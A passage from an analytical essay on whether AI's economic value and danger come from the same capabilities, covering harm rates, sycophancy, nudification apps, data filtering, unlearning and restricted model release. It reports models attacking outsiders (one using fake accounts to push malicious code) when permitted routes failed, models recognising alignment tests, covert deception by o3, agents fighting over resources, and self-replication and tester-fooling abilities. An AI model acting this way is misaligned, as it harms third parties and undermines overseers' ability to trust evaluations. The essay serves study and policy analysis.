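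When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an email account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may therefore reflect a lack of ability more than restraint, and a more skilled model with the same inclinations would attack more often.

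The newer Claude models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that the models took to be real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might attack less often on what it believed to be the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning invented results.

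The most useful comparison may be between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's broad assessment put them about level on alignment, yet one attacked in 60% of these runs and the other in 8%. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory, so its rate could have been higher.) A model's average behaviour evidently says little about what it will do on a long, difficult task when the permitted routes have failed. The harm rate is really a mixture:

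r = Σ pᵢ × rᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of tasks of type i and rᵢ is the harm rate on that type. Suppose a model does harm once in 10,000 ordinary tasks and once in ten very hard ones. If hard tasks make up 0.1% of its work, r is about 0.0002. If customers are impressed and raise that share to 5%, r is about 0.005, or 25 times higher, and the model hasn't changed at all. This is the mountain guide's problem, and it means that even r can rise as people give a trusted system harder work.

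### Do capable systems fail at random or in pursuit of a goal?

The damage from a failure also depends on whether the system's actions work towards something. An agent that makes unrelated mistakes may do great harm, but it won't keep trying different ways past the people correcting it. In The Hot Mess of AI, a January 2026 paper, Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured which kind of failure is more common. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

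Error = bias² + variance

Incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the average error across attempts, and variance is how much the error changes from one attempt to the next. An agent that overpays a supplier by $100 every time has only bias. If it instead overpays by $100 half the time and underpays by $100 the other half, it has only variance, and its incoherence is 100%.

The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be evidence against the view that an AI system would treat its operators as an obstacle, at least for models like those tested.

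Incoherence, however, is the share of total error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 80 to 10 as a model improves, while variance falls from 20 to 10, total error drops from 100 to 20, yet incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The better model has less error of both kinds, and its incoherence is higher only because bias² fell faster than variance.

Mythos 5's attack on the software project doesn't fit the accident picture well. In the replays with 16 edits, it attacked in every run, so the outcome varied little, and it kept looking for ways around obstacles. Everything it did was directed at finishing the assigned task, with no sign of a secret long-term aim. But a model can do serious damage by pursuing an ordinary goal too single-mindedly. Hägele and colleagues allow for this, and take their results as a reason to work harder on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

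Random failures also matter to customers because they are hard to plan around. If an agent with an 80% success rate always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks, a firm can learn which tasks to leave to people. If it instead has an 80% chance of success on every task, it would get the same task right five times in a row only about 33% of the time. These two agents would look the same on a test that reports only the average score.

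Researchers at Princeton University, led by Stephan Rabanser, tried to measure the difference in Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability, published in February 2026. They ran 14 models on two sets of agent tasks and used twelve measures to score whether an agent behaves consistently, handles small changes to the task, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The models are now several generations old, and twelve measures won't capture everything that can go wrong at work. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat a rising success rate as proof that r is falling equally fast.

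### Will buyers insist on safety?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the computer scientists behind the Princeton study, expect customers to prevent much of the danger. In their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that a new ability has little effect until organisations use it, and that organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. A bank won't let a system approve loans if it can't predict what the system will do. Developers who want the bank's business therefore have to make their systems reliable and controllable.

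They also think a system must usually prove itself on minor work before anyone trusts it with something important. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would annoy its first customers, and nobody would then trust it to run a power station. If so, developers partly need safety to sell their systems, because a lower r persuades customers to delegate more. The safety tax would then be smaller than it looks, and for some improvements it would be negative.

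There is evidence for this, including the Singapore group's finding that doubts about agents are slowing their adoption. Self-driving cars are another encouraging case. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permit. Its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business the following year, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept growing. But this outcome was due in large part to a regulator, and car crashes are highly visible failures.

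The Princeton findings can support either side. If reliability lags behind capability, cautious buyers have good reason to wait, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict they will. But the lag also suggests that developers have so far competed mainly on capability, since reliability should have improved faster if customers had been insisting on it.

A more basic difficulty is that buyers respond to the failures they see. Suppose an agent makes a $50 mistake at its owner's expense once in every 50 tasks, and does $5 million of damage to strangers once in every million. The small mistakes cost an average of $1 per task and the rare disaster costs $5, so five-sixths of the expected harm comes from the disaster. A firm that delegates 2,000 tasks a year will see about 40 small mistakes a year but has only about a 0.2% chance of seeing the disaster. A developer that halves the small mistakes can demonstrate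 this to the firm within months, but it couldn't do the same for halving the risk of disaster, and the firm wouldn't have paid for that damage anyway.

Both of the clearest failures above affected outsiders. The deleted file belonged to another team, and the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick was not a customer of Anthropic or AISI. The Singapore group observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argues that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to use them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers already provide enough of both.

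Good behavior on minor work also provides only limited reassurance. Mythos 5 looked acceptable in a broad assessment, then behaved badly on a difficult task when the permitted ways of completing it were blocked. A customer who started with easy work could have gone a long time without seeing that behavior.

Publicity can make up for some of this. Anthropic had to explain the July attack in public, and its later models attacked far less in AISI's scenarios, though publicity may not be the reason. Independent testers such as Gray Swan can also run more trials than any one buyer and publish the results. But this works best for fairly common failures. If a tester sees no harmful acts in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 runs without harm rule out rates above about 1%. Showing that a model causes a disaster less than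 once in a million tasks would take about three million realistic runs with no disasters.

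## Danger that comes with little economic value

Some of the harm AI does comes from systems that earn very little, or from abilities that no customer asks for. If serious danger can exist without much economic value, removing it should sacrifice little of that value, and value and danger share fewer capabilities than claimed.

### Sexual image abuse

A "nudification" app turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It needs very little autonomy, generality or competence, since it does one thing when a user presses a button. An app called DeepNude already did this in 2019.

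UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from surveys of about 1,000 children per country, so it leaves out children who never found out. Public figures are targets too. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) linked 46 of the women in the European Parliament, about one in six, to deepfake pornography. Eight of them had fake sexual images online at the time, and many of the others appeared on pages that put a nudification tool next to their biography.

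The AI nudifier business is tiny by the standards of the AI industry. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 dedicated websites and estimated that the trade was worth up to $36 million a year. Anthropic took in $36 million about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) gives a much larger figure, $3.9 billion, for the earnings of 135 phone apps that could undress people in photos. But that is everything the apps earned, and the investigators found them partly by searching for terms such as "AI photo editor", so much of the money may have come from ordinary editing. The harmful and valuable capabilities do overlap, because an online clothes shop also wants software that can change what a person in a photo is wearing. But the shop would lose very little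 if the software refused to undress people.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026, still allows companies to sell image systems that have adequate safeguards against nudification (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

Safeguards can make a large difference. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, made by his company's chatbot Grok. Over the next nine days Grok posted 4.4 million images on X, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. Output fell sharply once X limited image generation to paying users, and a week later X blocked requests to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website still produced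 sexual images in private. X's head of product had meanwhile announced record engagement, without mentioning the images, so the company may have had a commercial reason to delay the restrictions, even though the delay did not benefit the wider economy.

The dedicated sites have been harder to stop. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most visited were still open in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. They had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. Ten sites were tested with an AI-generated photo of a person who doesn't exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. At least two labelled their model as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download.

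The operator of such a site collects the fee while the person in the photo suffers the harm, so the operator has no reason to stop. Shultz and colleagues add that most of the harm happens on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. In the Singapore group's document, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the science of prevention as comparatively mature. Low adoption holds prevention back, and people can easily strip the safeguards out of downloadable models.

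For this kind of harm, danger doesn't rise with economic value. These websites would rank near the bottom of AI systems by revenue but near the top by sexual abuse. The claim that AI's value and danger come from the same capabilities therefore doesn't hold for every harm, but this is little evidence about whether developers can make the most valuable systems safe. These websites also show that a danger can persist even when stopping it would cost almost nothing, if the people who could stop it aren't the ones it hurts.

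### A drug-design model in reverse

In 2021, researchers at a small US drug-discovery company prepared a talk for an arms-control conference about how someone might misuse their work. Their software generated new molecules and penalised any that it predicted to be toxic. The researchers changed it to favour toxicity instead. In under six hours, it generated tens of thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* and withheld the operational details.

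Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes only that people can easily redirect such a search, not that the molecules would be as poisonous as predicted. Making a real weapon would take much more work. Kosal, an expert quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that producing a toxic compound and handling it safely takes sophisticated chemistry, and that this is harder still for a compound nobody has studied.

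The software had one narrow skill and no autonomy, so a system evidently doesn't need to be general to have a dangerous ability. But for that one skill, the study supports the claim that value and danger come from the same capability. A drug company has to predict toxicity to avoid it, and anyone with the same predictions can look for toxicity instead. Removing the ability would make the software worse at designing safe drugs.

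Generality still matters for the remaining steps. Someone with bad intentions might use a narrow model for the design and a general one for the practical know-how. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* says that a lack of this know-how used to hold non-experts back.

### Flattery, attachment and two meanings of value

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries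 later reported in the *New York Times* that users in the trial had also been more likely to come back every day.

People may keep using a chatbot that is bad for them. In October 2025, Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues tested this with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, yet they rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

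Economic value could mean either the revenue a company collects or the benefit its customers get, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot has one million subscribers who pay $10 a month and, on reflection, would value it at $15 a month. A more flattering version attracts another 200,000 subscribers at the same price, but on reflection subscribers would value it at only $9. Monthly revenue rises from $10 million to $12 million, while the monthly benefit to customers falls from $15 million to $10.8 million.

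| | Original | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Monthly revenue | $10 million | $12 million |
| Monthly benefit, before the price | $15 million | $10.8 million |

The company earns $2 million more a month while its customers get $4.2 million less value from the product. Whether real chatbots already make more money while benefiting their users less is uncertain, because nobody has good figures for how much users think, on reflection, they benefit. Social media is a precedent. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

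Attachment is harder to judge than flattery, since a lonely person may get real comfort from a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the heaviest users tended to be lonelier, but the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

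OpenAI has reduced these problems while keeping its business. It estimates that an October 2025 update cut responses that encouraged emotional reliance by about 80%. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from devoted users, only 0.1% of users were still choosing that model each day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

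Flattery fits the common-cause version well if value means revenue, since training on approval produced both the appeal and the harm. But if value means benefit, flattery is a defect, and removing it makes the product better. Society would then bear no safety tax, though the company might. The Singapore group proposes real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout like that of a new medicine. Such trials could measure benefits that revenue doesn't reflect.

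### Abilities that nobody buys

Customers don't pay for a model's ability to fool its testers or copy itself to another computer. Developers may still be unable to leave such abilities out.

Unfortunately, the dangerous capabilities with little economic value consist largely of skills that customers do buy. To copy itself, for example, a model would have to do several ordinary computer administration jobs, such as setting up a server and keeping software running. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 types of task. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of them when it had ten attempts at each task. AISI concluded that no model could yet manage the whole process, but that models were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now far behind the leading models.

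To fool a tester, a model has to work out what the tester expects and give a consistent false impression. A model that helps a lawyer prepare for a hostile cross-examination needs much the same understanding of people. Removing these abilities would probably damage products that people pay for, so in this respect AI's danger and its economic value do come from the same capabilities.

A model's inclination to misuse its skills is separate from the skills themselves. A firm gains nothing from an agent that hides its mistakes, and would pay to avoid one. Developers can reduce this danger without making the model less skilled. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research trained the model o3 to follow rules against deception, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising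 the tests. Developers can also restrict access, since a model can't copy files that it can't read.

When a model deceives testers, it also makes the evidence about every other danger unreliable. A company might wrongly conclude, for example, that it had removed the model's knowledge of weapons.

### Are any of the separable dangers catastrophic?

Image abuse and flattery are the easiest of these dangers to separate from useful work. Both can ruin lives, and families have blamed suicides on each. But the harm builds up one victim at a time, so governments and companies have a chance to respond before most of it happens. A chemical attack could kill many people at once, though poison doesn't spread from person to person as an infection does. A model's abilities to deceive testers and copy itself could contribute to a catastrophic loss of control, and developers would find these abilities the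 hardest to remove.

The worst dangers mostly come with the most valuable systems, plausibly because large-scale harm usually takes many different steps, and a system that can complete them all is also useful for much other work.

Biology may be an important exception. A pathogen spreads on its own, so a tool that helped design one could contribute to a catastrophe without being general or autonomous. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) report that most specialised models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, pose no substantial risk, but that a few could help someone make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous.

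Developers can often separate out this danger early, because the makers of a specialised model usually know what it is for before they train it, whereas a general model may pick up hazardous knowledge unintentionally. Hanke and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the small number of worrying projects at the funding stage. A review could recommend leaving certain data on viruses out of the training, a step that has made models worse at tasks involving viruses. The commercial loss would probably be small, but the medical loss might not be, because some of the same predictions help researchers design vaccines and treatments. The proposed review therefore weighs benefits as well as risks.

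No law requires such a review. An analysis of more than 1,100 biological models found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Most of these models may not need any. But developers often release them for anyone to download, and after that nobody can add safeguards to the copies or see what people do with them.

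## Economic value that comes with little danger

Most specialised models of biology pose no substantial risk, and a few of them have changed how biologists work. The existence of such useful and fairly harmless systems suggests that AI's value and its danger don't always come from the same capabilities. Developers have tried to create more of them by building systems that do a single job or that answer questions without acting, and by removing or restricting the most dangerous abilities of a general model.

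### Systems that do one job

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind gives away predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and said in November 2025 that over three million researchers had used AlphaFold. Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used it submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, although the keenest users may already have been unusually productive.

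AI has also quickly changed weather forecasting. DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on 39 years of weather records, uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to forecast the next ten days in under a minute on one machine. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% better than the physics-based one on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy. That summer, India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers. Forecasting models can do little harm beyond giving a wrong forecast, though that can ruin a harvest.

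Self-driving cars are more dangerous, since they can kill people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It estimates that they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In December 2025, however, Waymo recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses, and a power cut in San Francisco the same month left many cars stuck at dark traffic lights. Because the cars share flaws, each problem affected many of them at once, but neither could spread beyond the roads.

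So a narrow system can have a lower harm rate (r) than the people it replaces, and its narrowness limits the severity (L) of any harm. But such systems make up only a small part of the AI market. Waymo gave about 15 million rides in 2025. At roughly $20 each, that is $300 million, or less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Investors are more optimistic about narrow AI than this comparison suggests, since in February 2026 they valued Waymo at $126 billion, about a third of Anthropic's $380 billion. Revenue also understates the benefit of protein structures and public forecasts, which people get for free.

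Still, most of the money comes from general-purpose products. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers supplied about 70% of OpenAI's recurring revenue of roughly $13 billion a year. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company.

These products would be hard to replace with a collection of narrow ones. Specialised models suit weather and proteins because researchers had decades of good data and a clear measure of success. For example, a forecaster can check yesterday's prediction against today's weather. Nobody has millions of examples of correctly handled disputes with landlords to train a narrow model on.

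General models have also started to outperform specialised models at the tasks those models were built for, which is probably the strongest objection to relying on narrow AI. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. They did better than dedicated protein models without having been explicitly trained for the task. In another test, Mythos 5 had specialised protein-design tools but no human help. It chose where on each target a drug should bind, picked the tools, ran them and recovered from failures. It produced strong candidates for drug design for nine of the 14 targets. The narrow tools were still useful, but the general model did the work of the scientist who would normally operate them, and that work is much of what a drug company pays for.

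### Systems that answer without acting

The "tool AI" that Karnofsky proposed in 2012, which advises but doesn't act, would keep a much wider range of uses. Much of what people already do with AI fits this description. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified a large sample of messages. People were seeking information or advice in 49% of them and wanted output, such as a draft or a plan, in another 40%. Hardly any of this required ChatGPT to act in the outside world.

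The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, or roughly $97 billion a year across 82 million users. The estimate is rough because people find it hard to put a price on something they get for little or nothing. But it covers 2024, when few people had agents, so nearly all of that value came from answers.

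A firm that chooses a tool over an agent gives up the labour the agent would have saved, and competition will push many firms towards the agent. Even firms that keep a tool may end up using it like an agent. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". Someone who approves 200 recommendations a day without understanding them is a weak safeguard, because L falls only if that person would reject a disastrous one.

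Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, suggested another way to do without a general agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that people could get the full range of AI's abilities from many services, each with a limited task and limited resources. For a new bridge, one service might produce the design, another look for faults and another estimate the cost. Some services would help engineers develop new ones, so progress wouldn't depend on building one system that could do everything. No service would need a long-term plan, and each could check the work of others.

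Companies divide work among AI systems like this, but the "services" are often copies of the same general model with different instructions, so they share its knowledge and flaws. Limiting their tasks doesn't always prevent bad behaviour either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a "multiagent turf war" during an internal trial, in which agents that shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their assigned maths problems. Drexler's arrangement also still needs a person to combine the services' work, and the protein-design test showed that customers would like the AI to do that too.

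### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a system that understands the world well but has no goal of changing it. He and his colleagues described this design, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). That June, he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, with about $30 million to develop it.

The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and judges how probable each is. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

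P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are dangerous together. The risk is 1% under a theory that has a 90% chance of being right, and 60% under a theory that has a 10% chance. The system should answer 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 7%. A system that used only the most likely theory would answer 1%, which is much too confident. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability turn out to be true.

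Training is supposed to keep a Scientist AI from having goals of its own. Developers usually reward a chatbot when people like its answer, or an agent when it finishes a task, so either can learn to influence people or cheat. A Scientist AI would instead learn to match the probabilities that the evidence supports, with no reward for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, whereas harder optimisation of a flawed reward tends to produce more reward hacking. The training would also distinguish a fact from somebody's claim, since a system that imitates human writing will copy human lies and wishful thinking.

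An accurate answer can still affect events. If a trusted system predicts a run on a bank, its prediction may cause one. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed that developers sometimes hide the answer from everyone and score the system only on those occasions, so that it could never gain by making its own prediction come true.

There is much less evidence for Scientist AI than for narrow systems. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a working system that could compete with leading chatbots. In 2023, Edward Hu and colleagues, including Bengio, tried a related training method on language models. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on arithmetic problems and on a classification task with very few labelled examples. These results are encouraging for the method, but they are far from showing that a very capable system trained this way would have no goals.

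If Scientist AI works, the loss of value could be fairly small in science and medicine, where people want explanations and predictions. It would be larger in programming, where customers want finished software. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability of harm before an agent acted and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This would lower r and let firms keep their agents.

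The most serious objection is that a short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The program would query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result back and repeat. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a similar loop. Auto-GPT often got stuck, so a loop doesn't guarantee a good agent, but a system with much better judgement might get stuck less often.

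Such a loop would bring back some of the danger even if the system inside it had no goals of its own. The plan most likely to get a railway built in five years might include misleading the safety inspectors. A careful user could also ask how likely the plan is to hurt anyone, but a careless or malicious one wouldn't. Scientist AI might therefore remove the danger of a system with unwanted goals while leaving most of the danger from misuse. Whoever ran it would still have to decide who could use it and what they could ask.

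### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can also keep a model general while trying to prevent it from learning the most dangerous skills, for example by filtering the text it learns from.

To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2026). They listed terms common in writing about hazardous biology and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small AI classifier to put harmless documents back during the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

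The unfiltered model answered about half the biology questions correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues used. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge answers without seeing the list of options, but their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up, quickly stopped working even when the retraining text was harmless.

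For knowledge of this kind, the result is good evidence against the claim that AI's value and danger come from identical capabilities, because filtering removed the hazardous knowledge and left unrelated skills intact, and the researchers made a serious attempt to put the knowledge back. But the models were small, and they could still use hazardous information supplied with the question. An agent with a search engine could therefore look up some of what its developers had filtered out. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text. O'Brien has warned that filtering alone is not enough for models that anyone can download, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

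Anthropic's filtering study had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without that text. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they describe this as a one-third reduction:

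(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, programming or prose. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so a drop of three percentage points is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model like Meta's largest Llama-3, which scored 85% on the biology questions.

Chen and colleagues could make the filter stricter, but this reduced the model's performance most in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also had trouble defining harmful content for a classifier. The classifier that did best on AI-written test documents did poorly on real training text. When they added it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than an unfiltered model.

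Filtering training data more finely may remove dangerous abilities with less harm to useful ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced the unwanted ability by the same amount with less damage to other abilities. The method also worked better on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as an unfiltered one. It is unclear whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger, but the trend is encouraging.

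### Unlearning

A developer may discover a hazardous ability only after spending heavily on training. Unlearning methods try to remove it from the finished model. Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test in 2024, scrambled one model's internal activity on hazardous topics. Its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on the hacking questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

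Despite those promising figures, most of the knowledge was still in the model. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it by retraining the model on ten unrelated examples. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested other unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asking about the rest. Learning one fact shouldn't help with an unrelated one, yet the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which means the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

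AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* says clean removal is hard because a model can't learn biology without coming across virology. Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to separate the two during training. They reserved some of a small model's parameters for the unwanted subject, let clearly labelled text on that subject change only those parameters, and deleted them at the end. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after Li and colleagues' method.

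### Why hacking is harder to remove than facts about pathogens

A fact about how a particular virus infects cells appears in a limited number of documents and is rarely useful for a model's other tasks. It took laboratory experiments to discover, so someone who has never read it can't easily work it out. Removing those documents from the training data can leave a model without that knowledge.

A developer could also filter hacking manuals out of a model's training data, but the model would still learn most of what an intruder needs from ordinary programming, as Mythos Preview apparently did. Because programs give immediate feedback, the model could also try an exploit, see it fail and try again, and so rediscover much of what the filter removed.

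Filtering out enough programming text to keep a model from learning to hack would ruin the product. Claude Code's revenue gives some idea of how much money would be lost. Li and colleagues got a model to score low on hacking questions, but that doesn't refute this, because a multiple-choice test mostly measures what a model knows about hacking rather than whether it can hack.

Biology may become more like hacking as models improve. The Mythos models' success at predicting virus assembly apparently came from general biological reasoning rather than memorised facts. The *System Card* describes a related exercise in plant biology, in which three teams of biologists who knew little about the disease and three teams of specialists worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed every specialist team. Six teams are too few to settle much, but the result suggests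 that general skill can make up for missing expertise. If so, filtering out facts would protect less, although even a model that reasons very well can't deduce the result of every experiment.

### Giving the full model to a few

If a developer can't remove an ability without wrecking the product, it can restrict who uses it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the members. About 150 organisations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

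Restricting access kept almost everyone from using the model, and therefore from misusing it. Besides free use of the model, Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the caution may have been justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", and compares it to OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. The jump in hacking ability that Epoch AI found makes it less likely that the caution was purely a stunt.

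The head start is temporary. O'Brien and colleagues note that downloadable models tend to be only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. Restricted release gives defenders some months to prepare. How much this time helps depends on how quickly they can install fixes.

### Sending risky questions to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similar new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its hacking safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 has extra safeguards so that Anthropic can sell it to the public. When somebody asks Fable 5 about a sensitive subject, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

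To catch hacking requests, a small program called a probe checks the model's internal activity during every conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. On one exploit-writing test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. In another test, run by Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

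Anthropic also had an AI try to trick its models into completing short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns per task. The AI succeeded on 57% of tasks with Opus 4.8, which had weaker safeguards, and on 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple. The low figure means that Fable 5 gave attackers little extra help, not that its release made them worse off, since they could still use Opus 4.8.

By Anthropic's early count, more than 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model. If the rest lost a fifth of their value, customers as a whole would lose at most about 1%, which is very little for such a large reduction in successful attacks.

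But the safeguards affect some users more than this average suggests. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own staff's drug-design work about tenfold, so outside biologists were missing something valuable. An August update cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 4.8 by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

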